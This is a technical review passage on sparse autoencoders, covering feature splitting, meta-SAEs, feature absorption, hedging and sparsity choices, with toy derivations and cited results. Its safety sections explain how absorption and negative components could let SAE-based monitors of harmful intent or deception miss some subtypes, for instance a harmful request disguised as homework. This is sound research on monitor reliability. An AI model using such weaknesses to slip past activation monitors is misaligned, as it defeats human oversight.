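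On DINOv2, an image model from Meta, they found the best single latent for each labelled object class and divided its F1 score by a linear probe's. For TopK SAEs, this ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. The independence assumption therefore explains some of the fragmentation, but most of the gap to the probe remained. Reconstruction also got worse, mainly in fine detail.

Ordinary SAEs for language models also treat each token separately, even though a topic or an intention usually lasts for many tokens. Mencattini and colleagues did not test their method on text. A monitor can partly compensate by combining readings over a whole passage, so that a latent that is inactive on one token can still trigger an alert if it activates on the next.

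### Are there smallest units?

If there were one right level of detail, an engineer could in principle find it once and look for harmful intent there. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. The new latents found by stitching show that smaller SAEs are incomplete. To test whether the latents of larger SAEs are atomic, the researchers used meta-SAEs, which are trained on the atoms of another SAE instead of on a model's activations.

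"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" took an SAE for GPT-2 small with 49,152 latents and trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on its decoder directions. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. To test these decompositions, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of the meta-latents behind an SAE latent and tried to pick that latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

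*Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same meta-SAE approach, examined one split in detail. A latent for the word "talk" in an SAE with 24,576 latents became seven latents in an SAE twice as wide, including one for "talk" as a noun and one for "talk" at the start of a sentence. The study lists the meta-latents for six of the seven, and all six share a meta-latent for talking or speaking. The larger SAE therefore still contained the general concept as a component shared by several latents, even though a narrow latent was not active every time the concept appeared.

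Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues also used the meta-latents to edit the model. When they replaced GPT-2's latent for Tokyo with the one for Paris, the model's answers for country, language, continent and currency all changed together. With a suitable combination of meta-latents, they could make the model prefer French and the euro as Tokyo's language and currency while still placing the city in Japan. The test was informal and covered three cities, but it suggests that meta-latents affect the model's output as well as describing its latents.

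The meta-latents may not be the true units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, and its training also rewards sparsity, so its latents could be combinations too. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues say they would not be surprised if meta-latents were no more atomic than the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a canonical dictionary, and recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

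### Broad latents that come back

Peng and colleagues defend the older idea of a fixed set of true features. Their recovery principle implies that a larger SAE with the right sparsity should keep the common factors that a smaller one found and add rarer ones. They extend the principle to families in which a parent factor is active whenever one of its two children is. For such a family, a large enough dictionary should contain a latent that is active whenever the parent is, and one for each child. The theorem establishes only when each latent is active, because the atoms can shift without changing the fit. For example, part of the parent's direction can be subtracted from a child's atom if the parent's latent takes a higher value to compensate.

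They explain splitting with a family of three factors: pet, dog and cat.

- If the SAE has one latent to spare for the family, it learns a blend that is active on all pets.
- With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". Each text needs only one of them, but no latent is active on all pets.
- With three latents, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately. Each text then needs two active latents.

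On this account, the blue squares and the several kinds of "talk" appear at a middle stage. The broad latent should return once the SAE has enough latents and is allowed to activate enough of them at once.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on embeddings of 90 million texts. They counted two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the atoms for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. Latents with similar directions can still be active on different texts, as "pet plus dog" illustrates, so they also compared when the latents were active. By that measure, the shares were 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

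Many latents also reappeared when the training data changed. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their atoms, compared with at most 15%, and usually about 1%, for principal component analysis.

The clearest case of a broad latent that disappeared and came back is the one for words starting with "a". The table gives the recall of the best general latent for these words in the Gemini SAEs, broken down by four two-letter beginnings.

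| Width | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the cases that the general latent missed. At 131,072, the general latent covered all four groups again, alongside specific latents for each.

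However, Peng and colleagues also raised k from 32 to 128 as the SAEs grew, so width alone may not have brought the latent back. When they gave the smaller SAEs the same k as the largest ones, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. This fits with Chanin and colleagues, who found that splits are more common at low L0, and it weakens the prediction that lost parent latents return as width increases.

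It could also reconcile the two sides. The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues studied grew from 6,144 to 98,304 latents while their L0 stayed at about 43. Peng and colleagues predict that such SAEs would keep learning combinations no matter how wide they became. They predict the same for Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, where latents for San Francisco landmarks cluster around one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

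Dorrell's result that splitting never ends is also consistent with the recovery principle, because the two make different assumptions. Dorrell studied an L1 penalty and dictionaries of unlimited width, whose atoms can be almost parallel. Peng and colleagues assume a fixed number of active latents, atoms that stay well apart, and fewer latents than true factors. Their principle would not rule out further splitting in an SAE with more latents than true factors.

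### From embedding models to chat models

An embedding model's vector mostly records what a text is about, but a chat model's activations also carry grammar, position and plans for the next word. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents in one SAE that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. The number of concepts active at once may therefore be quite different in a chat model, and nobody knows how high k would need to be. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test.

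Paulo and Belrose found only 30% agreement between SAEs of the same width trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds. Even allowing for their stricter matching rule, a persistence of 70% across widths would be surprising in that model.

An engineer can check a concept by training SAEs at several combinations of width and k, then measuring the recall of the best single latent on each subtype of harmful request. If recall is uneven across subtypes at a low k but evens out at a higher k, the low-k SAE was probably too sparse. Widening the dictionary is less likely to help with a concept that is rare in the SAE's training text, because the recovery principle applies only to the most common factors.

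## Feature absorption: a general latent that goes silent on specific cases

Wide SAEs can show feature absorption, in which a latent appears to track a general concept but stays at zero on certain inputs that contain it. A more specific latent is active on those inputs, and its atom includes part of the general concept's direction. For example, a latent for animals might respond to cats, horses and birds but never to elephants, because the elephant latent's atom already contains the animal direction.

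Absorption is harder to notice than ordinary feature splitting because the general latent still exists and works most of the time. Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect, call it an interpretability illusion.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let f₁ be the direction of a parent factor, such as "animal", and f₂ the direction of its child, such as "elephant". The two directions are orthogonal unit vectors. Each factor has the value 1 when present, and the child never occurs without the parent. If we ignore all other factors, every activation is 0, f₁, or f₁ + f₂.

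The proof by Chanin and colleagues gives the child's atom a share δ of the parent direction, from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The encoder rows e and atoms d are

e₁ = f₁ − δf₂  d₁ = f₁

e₂ = f₂  d₂ = f₂ + δf₁

For the activation f₁, the code is (1, 0) and the reconstruction is f₁. For f₁ + f₂, the code is (1 − δ, 1) and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ, but the L1 penalty for an input with both factors is 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1 as absorption increases.

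Part of this saving comes only from the child's atom growing longer, since a longer atom needs a smaller value. SAEs with an L1 penalty usually keep their atoms at length one to prevent this. The child latent's value is then √(1 + δ²), and the cost becomes

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This is 2 without absorption, 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and √2 ≈ 1.41 at full absorption, the same reduction as for the "blue square" latent. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for factors of any strength. The value keeps falling as δ rises from 0 to 1, so training can move towards full absorption in small steps. L0, the number of active latents, drops from two to one only at full absorption, when the parent latent reaches zero. This is the reduction that matters in a TopK SAE.

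The reverse arrangement, in which the parent's atom contains some of the child's direction, does not work because the SAE would then reconstruct the parent incorrectly whenever the parent occurred without the child.

Suppose the parent is present in 25% of activations and the child in 5%. The average L1 penalty is then 0.20 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 without absorption and 0.27 with it. Absorption reduces the penalty by about 10%, but the parent latent doesn't fire on the fifth of the parent's occurrences that also contain the child. A monitor that uses this latent has 80% recall overall but 0% on those cases.

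### Full and partial absorption in toy models

The proof shows that absorption lowers the loss within one family of encoders and decoders, but not that training leads to it. To test whether it does, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four factors at right angles to one another in 50 dimensions. One factor was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the factors occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

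The researchers then let the second factor (the child) occur only together with the first (the parent), keeping the child's overall frequency at 5%. The parent's atom was still correct, but its encoder row now contained a negative amount of the child's direction, which switched the latent off whenever the child was present. The child's atom had become a mixture of both factors, while the two unrelated latents were still perfect. The result matches the proof at δ = 1. Inspecting only the atoms would have missed the parent's exception, which was in the encoder.

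In that experiment, the parent factor had the same strength on every input. When its strength varies, the child latent cannot represent it accurately, because the latent's atom contains the parent and child factors in a fixed ratio. The parent latent then supplies a small correction, which results in partial absorption. The table gives examples from an SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on a parent of varying strength.

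| True parent | True child | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

A monitor on the parent latent with an alarm threshold of 0.3 would miss all three inputs that contain the child. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch two of them but would probably cause more false alarms in a real SAE.

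Absorption can occur even when the child sometimes appears without the parent. In another run, the parent was absent in 5% of the child's occurrences, and the parent latent's value was 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. Absorption can also occur without an L1 penalty. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 factors, including one parent and child pair, showed the same pattern.

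### The latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by using the first-letter task on Gemma 2 2B again. One layer 3 SAE, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S (F1 score 0.81). The latent responded to most such words but not to "short", although a linear probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it.

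A different latent was active on "short" and on variants such as "SHORT". Its atom had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But its value on "short" was about five times the main latent's usual value, so it added about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as the main latent usually did.

The researchers then tested whether the model used this component. They added the SAE's error term back, set each latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's score for the correct letter changed relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" latent changed this relative score by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5.

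That result alone could mean the model needs to identify the word "short" before spelling it. So the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent's atom and repeated the test. Setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model had therefore been using the atom's S component, not the rest of its content.

An engineer who looked at the inputs that activate the S latent most strongly would find only words starting with S, and would have no reason to suspect that the latent fails to activate on some S words. The description of the other latent would mention the word "short" but probably not its first letter.

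### Measuring how often it happens

Chanin and colleagues turned this case study into a metric, the absorption rate. They first used k-sparse probes to find the main latents for each letter, allowing for splits. They then collected the words that the linear probe classified correctly but on which every main latent was silent. For each of these words, they estimated the effect of setting each latent to zero. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions:

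- Its atom has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's direction.
- Its effect is larger than the next latent's by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. The researchers chose both thresholds after inspecting examples, but report that the results are not sensitive to the exact values. For example, any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would have worked about as well.

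The metric probably underestimates absorption because it misses all partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, the model has copied the letter information from the word to the position where it will write its answer, so editing the word's activation has little effect.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of eight tests for SAEs, revised the metric to cover partial absorption and all layers. Their version does not edit the model. It measures how much each active latent contributes to the probe's direction p, which is the latent's value multiplied by the inner product of its atom with p. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents and A the total of all positive contributions from other latents. If the main latents account for less of p than the activation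 contains, the word's score is

A / (A + M)

Otherwise the score is zero. The final result is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

In the second row of the toy table, the parent latent contributes 0.22 to the parent direction and the child latent contributes the remaining 0.78, so the revised score is 0.78. The original metric would not count this case because the parent latent is still active.

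The revised metric may overestimate absorption because its default settings count any other latent with a positive contribution as absorbing, however small its overlap with the probe. Some of that overlap is ordinary interference between atoms.

Rates of partial and complete absorption can differ greatly in the same SAE. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) measured both for a ReLU SAE on Mistral 7B. On average, latents other than the main ones accounted for 66.1% of the first-letter representation. In only 17.0% of cases were the main latents all below the activity threshold, with another latent clearly taking over. The 17.0% figure is more relevant to a monitor that only checks whether a latent is active, while the 66.1% figure is more relevant to one that compares the latent's value with a high threshold.

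### Width and sparsity

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The tests covered SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with JumpReLU, L1 and TopK designs. Absorption rates were higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the same trend for ReLU and TopK SAEs at three widths.

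Both trends fit the derivation. A wider SAE has room for more specific latents, each of which can absorb part of a general one, and a lower L0 increases the benefit of using one fewer active latent. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes one case in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that responded to "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent.

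Raising L0 reduces absorption but makes latents less precise. On the first-letter task, SAEs with a low L0 had latents with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 had latents with low precision and high recall. Average F1 scores were highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best L0 varied by letter. No SAE matched the linear probe at any setting.

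### Matryoshka SAEs

The most widely tested remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, whose nested groups of latents each have to reconstruct the activation. Bussmann and colleagues arrange the latents in a fixed order, choose several group sizes m and add up the groups' squared errors:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The full loss also includes a small term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. The sparsity rule is separate, and their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B used BatchTopK.

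Suppose the smallest group contains the parent latent and the child latent belongs only to a larger group. On the activation f₁ + f₂, the smallest group's squared error is 1 if the parent latent is fully active and 2 if it is silent. Full absorption thus adds 1 to the reconstruction loss but reduces an L1 penalty of weight λ by only 0.59λ, so it would lower the total loss only if λ were above about 1.7.

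A little partial absorption still lowers the loss, because when δ is small, the L1 saving, which is roughly proportional to δ, outweighs the small group's error, which grows as δ². With λ = 0.1, the best δ in this example is about 0.05. In a toy model with several levels of parents and children, Bussmann and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE recovered the factors with only small overlaps between parents' and children's atoms. Its parent latents also remained active whichever child was present, unlike those of a standard SAE.

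This protection depends on the order of the latents. If a parent and its child always enter the same groups, the incentive for absorption remains. Bussmann and colleagues tried two versions, and the one that draws group sizes at random for each batch makes this less likely. The small groups can also mix correlated concepts because they have few latents.

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs trained on the same data from Gemma 2 2B. The Matryoshka SAE had the least absorption at the usual L0 values of 40 to 200. They reported that hierarchical designs such as Matryoshka outperformed the others by 30% to 40% on this test and one other. As width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption worsened in all the other designs but only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE.

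The Matryoshka SAE reconstructs somewhat less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs and takes modestly longer to train. Above an L0 of 200, it was often no better than the others across the benchmark. Its advantage may also depend on the model. When Dalili and Mahdavi compared SAEs of equal size on GPT-2 small, complete first-letter absorption was lower in the BatchTopK SAE than in the Matryoshka SAE. Karvonen and colleagues also found substantially different patterns on the small model Pythia-160M, probably because small models represent concepts such as spelling less robustly.

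### Other remedies and their costs

**Tied weights.** Absorption requires the parent's encoder row to differ from its atom, since the row has to subtract the child's direction. Tying the weights forces the two to be equal, so the parent latent's row is f₁ and the latent has the value 1 whenever the parent is present. In toy models, this removed absorption, even with ten factors in nine dimensions. But reconstruction was no longer perfect in that crowded case, because tied weights prevent the encoder from adjusting its rows to reduce interference between overlapping atoms. The toy results do not show how much tying the weights would worsen reconstruction on a language model.

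When a child's atom completely absorbs the parent's direction, the cosine similarity between the two atoms rises from 0 to 0.71. OrtSAE adds an orthogonality penalty, which discourages similar atoms. Jin and colleagues object that the penalty acts only on the decoder, while absorption is a fault in when latents activate. The penalty may also distort atoms whose true directions overlap, such as those for "Christmas" and "December".

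Jin and colleagues propose an alternative penalty, C²R, to encourage consistency across inputs. It pairs each latent with the one whose atom is most similar. For each latent in the pair, it squares the values across a batch, adds them up and takes the square root. The penalty is the sum of the two results, weighted by the squared similarity of the atoms. In a batch of 100 inputs from the toy model, 20 contain only the parent and five contain both factors. The unweighted sum is √25 + √5, or 7.24, without absorption and √20 + √10, or 7.63, with full absorption. The weight also rises from 0 to 0.5, so absorption adds to the loss.

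Jin and colleagues report that C²R reduces splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. Their guarantee holds only if the parent's total strength on its own is large enough compared with the child's, which was true for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they checked. Because C²R identifies pairs by the similarity of their atoms, it could also discourage an SAE from separating two distinct concepts with similar directions.

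**Groups of latents.** Dalili and Mahdavi's design, SASA, replaces single latents with groups of six and limits how many groups can be active. If a parent and child share a group, activating both still counts as one active group, so absorption doesn't reduce the count. The table compares SASA with the best result from TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2 small.

| Measure | SASA | Best of the other three |
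|---|---|---|
| Complete first-letter absorption | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Absorption in ten concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Next-token performance kept | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Interpretability score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The difference in next-token performance is larger than it looks, because SASA loses 1.3% while the best alternative loses 0.3%. The comparison on concept families also favours SASA, since each of its groups of six latents is scored as one unit but the other SAEs' latents are scored individually. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups to two latents, absorption in the families rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the best of the other designs.

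In KronSAE, a latent can be active only when two simpler units are both active. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that KronSAE had lower absorption than the baselines on Gemma 2 2B, at L0 values from 8 to 64.

None of these remedies eliminates absorption on a real language model, and most of the evidence for them comes from the first-letter task.

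### Evidence beyond spelling

Dalili and Mahdavi provide the closest published evidence on absorption in concepts a person might want to monitor. They tested ten concept families, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals, using naturally occurring text instead of spelling prompts. The best conventional SAE had an absorption score of 46.4%, so absorption is not limited to first letters. But these are everyday categories whose members are mostly single words, and an SAE can easily learn a specific latent for each word.

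Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied families of nouns, such as fruits, but they use "absorption" for a different effect. In their theory, a whole family is absorbed when the SAE represents it with one shared parent atom and no child atoms. Suppose k children are active at once and each has its own component of length α in addition to the parent direction. Separate child atoms reconstruct the activation exactly at a sparsity cost of λk. A single parent atom costs λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The parent atom is therefore cheaper when

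λ > α²k / (k − 1)

When only one child is active, using the parent atom never gives a lower loss, so the formula does not apply to a word such as "short". In tests on Pythia-160M, the similarity of SAE atoms to parent and child directions followed the predicted order across held-out noun families. This suggests that dictionaries reflect hierarchies of meaning, but it does not show how often a general latent fails to activate on a specific case.

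### Would it affect safety concepts?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of absorption for harmful intent, deception or any other safety concept. The argument that a monitor would miss certain kinds of harm therefore rests on theory and on results from spelling and everyday categories.

Many safety concepts have the required parent-child form. A request for help with building a bomb is always a harmful request, and a fabricated alibi is always a deception. But chemistry does not imply harmful intent, so if a chemistry latent absorbed the harmful-intent direction, the SAE would reconstruct harmless chemistry questions incorrectly. The toy results on imperfect co-occurrence suggest an intermediate case, such as a slang term for a drug that appears almost entirely in harmful requests. Its latent might absorb part of the harmful-intent direction, making the general latent activate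 more weakly.

The logical relation is not enough for absorption to occur. The model must also represent the parent as a direction that its children share. For first letters, the linear probes and the ablation tests support this. For deception, the model might instead use unrelated directions for fabrication, omission and flattery, and then there would be no general direction to absorb. The SAE must also have a latent for the specific case. Absorption reduces the average sparsity penalty in proportion to how often the child occurs, so the general latent is more likely to go silent on common subtypes than on very rare ones. A harmful request of a type that barely appears in the SAE's training text is unlikely to have its own latent, though the general latent may miss it for other reasons.

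The first-letter spelling task may also exaggerate the risk, because it tests a single token, and if the general latent is silent on that token, it misses the feature completely. Harmful intent usually extends over a whole request. If a latent for "detonator" absorbs the harmful-intent direction on one token, the general latent may still be active on the tokens around it.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) divides lies into types and compares detectors trained on Gemma 2 27B's activations with detectors trained on SAE latents. The SAE detectors performed equally well or slightly worse on most datasets. These results don't rule out severe absorption in individual latents, because each SAE detector combines many latents, and a specific latent can make up for a general one that is silent.

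In the toy model, absorption moves information about the parent to another latent without removing it from the code, so a monitor that reads both latents has full recall. This is only a partial solution because the second latent is hard to find. In the "short" case, its similarity with the relevant direction was only 0.12.

Measuring absorption for harmful intent would require labelled prompts for each subtype of harm and a linear probe that works on all of them. Researchers could choose the main latents on one set of prompts, then collect the prompts in a second set that the probe flags but those latents don't fire on. If these prompts are concentrated in a few subtypes, and a specific latent supplies the probe's direction in each, absorption is the likely cause. Setting the specific latents to zero, once with the probe's direction in their atoms and once with it removed, would then show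 whether the model uses the absorbed information, for instance to refuse harmful requests.

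## Mixing of correlated concepts when an SAE is too narrow or too sparse

Absorption gets worse as an SAE gets wider, but an SAE too narrow to give two correlated concepts a latent each tends to blend part of one concept into the latent for the other. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named this effect feature hedging in their 2025 paper *Feature Hedging*. They expect it to be the norm in SAEs for language models, because even very wide SAEs seem to miss some concepts and nearly every concept correlates with others.

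An SAE with enough latents can blend concepts too, if its sparsity rule lets too few of them be active at once.

### One latent for two concepts

Suppose a parent factor occurs alone in 20% of activations and together with its child in 5%. Each has the value 1 when present, and their directions f₁ and f₂ are at right angles. The SAE has one latent, and its encoder row and atom are the same unit vector l, which lies at an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂. It reconstructs x as (l · x)l, so its squared error is ‖x‖² − (l · x)². The angle with the lowest average error is therefore the one that maximises the average of (l · x)², which is

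0.20 cos²θ + 0.05 (cos θ + sin θ)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

tan 2θ = 2(0.05)/0.20 = 0.5

so θ is about 13 degrees, and the latent contains about 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent. This tilt raises the error on activations with the parent alone from 0 to 0.05, but lowers the error on activations with both from 1 to 0.55. The average falls from 0.050 to 0.038. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on data with these probabilities, the child's component was about a quarter of the parent's, in both the encoder row and the atom.

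The tilt grows as the parent occurs alone less often. If the parent occurs alone in 10% of activations and with the child in 30%, the same formula gives a tilt of 40 degrees, close to an even blend.

Hedging can also occur between factors that are not parent and child, but the decoder bias then matters. Suppose the latent has the value 1 exactly when factor 1 is present. The reconstruction then contains one fixed amount of factor 2 when the latent is active and another when it is not. The squared error is lowest when each amount equals the average of factor 2 over the corresponding inputs. The bias should therefore contain P(f₂ | no f₁), and the atom should contain P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | no f₁). The table applies this calculation to the four cases that Chanin and colleagues trained.

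| Relation of factor 2 to factor 1 | P(f₂ given f₁) | P(f₂ without f₁) | Factor 2 in the atom | Factor 2 in the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Child | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The trained SAEs followed this pattern. With independent factors, the latent contained no factor 2, and the bias contained 0.2 of it. With negatively correlated factors, the latent contained a negative amount of factor 2. A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing for the positively correlated pair, where the blended latent would otherwise be active on some extra inputs, but not for the parent and child or the negatively correlated pair.

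The negative components could matter for a monitor. Harmful intent is presumably rarer than average in texts about schoolwork, so a latent for harmful intent might contain a negative amount of the schoolwork direction. If that amount were −0.1, a user who disguised a harmful request as homework, giving it a schoolwork value of 3, would lower the latent's reading by 0.3. Nobody has reported this case.

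### Telling hedging from absorption

Hedging and absorption can affect the same parent and child, depending on whether the SAE has room for both.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the loss that favours it | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty or limit |
| Latents for the two factors | Only one factor has a latent | Both factors have latents |
| Parent's encoder row | Gains some of the child's direction | Loses some of the child's direction |
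| Parent's atom | Gains some of the child's direction | Stays correct |
| Relation needed | Any correlation | Parent and child |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Improves | Worsens |

The difference in the atoms suggested a test for real SAEs. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained it on another 250 million. For comparison, they also continued training the original SAE on those same additional tokens. If the old atoms contained parts of concepts that the new latents now represented, they should have lost those parts. The hedging degree measures how much the old atoms changed along the new atoms' directions, minus the change expected along 64 random directions.

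On Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, though it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. Part of the decline may come from the measure itself, which averages over all the old latents. Adding 64 latents widens a 128-latent SAE by 50%, but a 65,536-latent SAE by only 0.1%. Feature splitting could also move an old atom, for example when a latent for all pets becomes one for cats because dogs now have their own latent. A positive score is therefore evidence of mixing, but it does not measure how much of each latent is wrong.

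Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link to style sheets. The toy models predict this kind of related pair.

### Trading one fault for the other

The small groups of latents that protect a Matryoshka SAE from absorption are in effect narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging. Absorption and hedging push the parent's encoder row in opposite directions, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make them cancel out by adjusting the weight of each group's loss.

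One toy model had a parent concept and three child concepts, and its SAE had a small group containing only the parent's latent. The SAE showed absorption when the small group's loss had zero weight, and hedging when that loss alone determined the parent's latent. With a weight of 0.25 on that loss, the latents were nearly perfect.

The Matryoshka SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B had five nested groups, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and each group's loss was weighted at a fixed fraction of the next larger group's. A fraction of about 0.75 gave better results than either a standard Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and one test of whether concepts are separate. It also kept most of the reduction in absorption. A second test of separation, which should have measured much the same thing, gave better results at a higher fraction. One weight per group cannot balance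 every family of concepts, because the right weight depends on how often each parent concept occurs with its child concepts.

### Too few active latents

In the examples so far, one factor had no latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Sparse but Wrong* that mixing also occurs when the SAE has enough latents for every factor but its L0 is lower than the true L0, the average number of factors active per input. They consider this another form of hedging.

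Their smallest model had five factors in 20 dimensions, each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first factor had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five factors perfectly. When the researchers started another SAE at this solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from the solution. The latents for the other four factors each gained a positive component of the first factor but none of one another's factors. When the correlation was −0.4, they gained a negative component, and when it was zero, there was no mixing. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the factors.

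A larger model had 50 factors in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again learned every factor. With an L0 of 5, every latent was mixed, and the latents for the most common factors were the worst. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixed, but many were correct.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then used 100,000 samples to compare the squared error of the trained SAE with an L0 of 5 to that of an SAE with the true dictionary and the same L0. The trained SAE's error was 2.73 and the true dictionary's was 4.88. Because the trained SAE had a much lower loss than the true dictionary, the failure did not come from poor optimisation.

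### Why the true dictionary is not even a local minimum

Their proof considers a TopK SAE whose atoms equal the true directions, all at right angles, and tilts one atom slightly. Atom i becomes fᵢ + εfⱼ, scaled back to length one. If both factors have the value 1 when present, the squared error along these two directions depends on which latents are active:

- If latent i is active and factor j is present but left out, the error changes from 1 to (1 − ε)²/(1 + ε²), which is 0.80 when ε is 0.1.
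- If latent i is active and factor j is absent, the error rises from 0 to about ε², or 0.01.
- If both latents are active, the error rises from 0 to about 2ε², or 0.02.

The gain in the first case is proportional to ε, while the losses in the other two are proportional to ε². A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error if the first case ever occurs, which it must if any input has more than k active factors. Gradient descent that starts at the true dictionary will then move away from it.

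The proof explains only part of the experimental pattern. It requires only that two factors sometimes occur together, so it predicts mixing even for independent factors, but the toy model showed no mixing in that case. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also use the theorem to explain the negative components, but the proof relies on a case where both factors are positive, which can only produce positive mixing. The mismatch probably arises because the SAE in the proof has no biases. A decoder bias can supply the average amount of a factor that the code leaves out, and what then remains for the atoms depends on the correlation, as in the one-latent table.

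In these toy models, an L0 that is too high does less damage. The researchers trained SAEs whose L0 moved gradually to the correct value of 11 and stayed there for the last sixth of training. An SAE that started at 20 ended with the correct factors, but one that started at 2 kept many wrong latents, apparently because it was stuck in a local minimum. An engineer who is unsure of the right L0 is therefore safer starting high and lowering it.

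### Using the similarity of atoms to choose L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. They averaged the absolute cosine similarity of every pair of atoms. If two atoms at right angles each gain a share γ of the same third direction, their similarity rises from 0 to γ², so a share of 0.2 gives a similarity of 0.04. Random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017, so mixing on this scale would be visible if it affected most pairs.

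In the 50-factor model, the average was lowest at the true L0 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. It was still roughly lowest there when the researchers put the factors in only 40 dimensions, which made their directions overlap.

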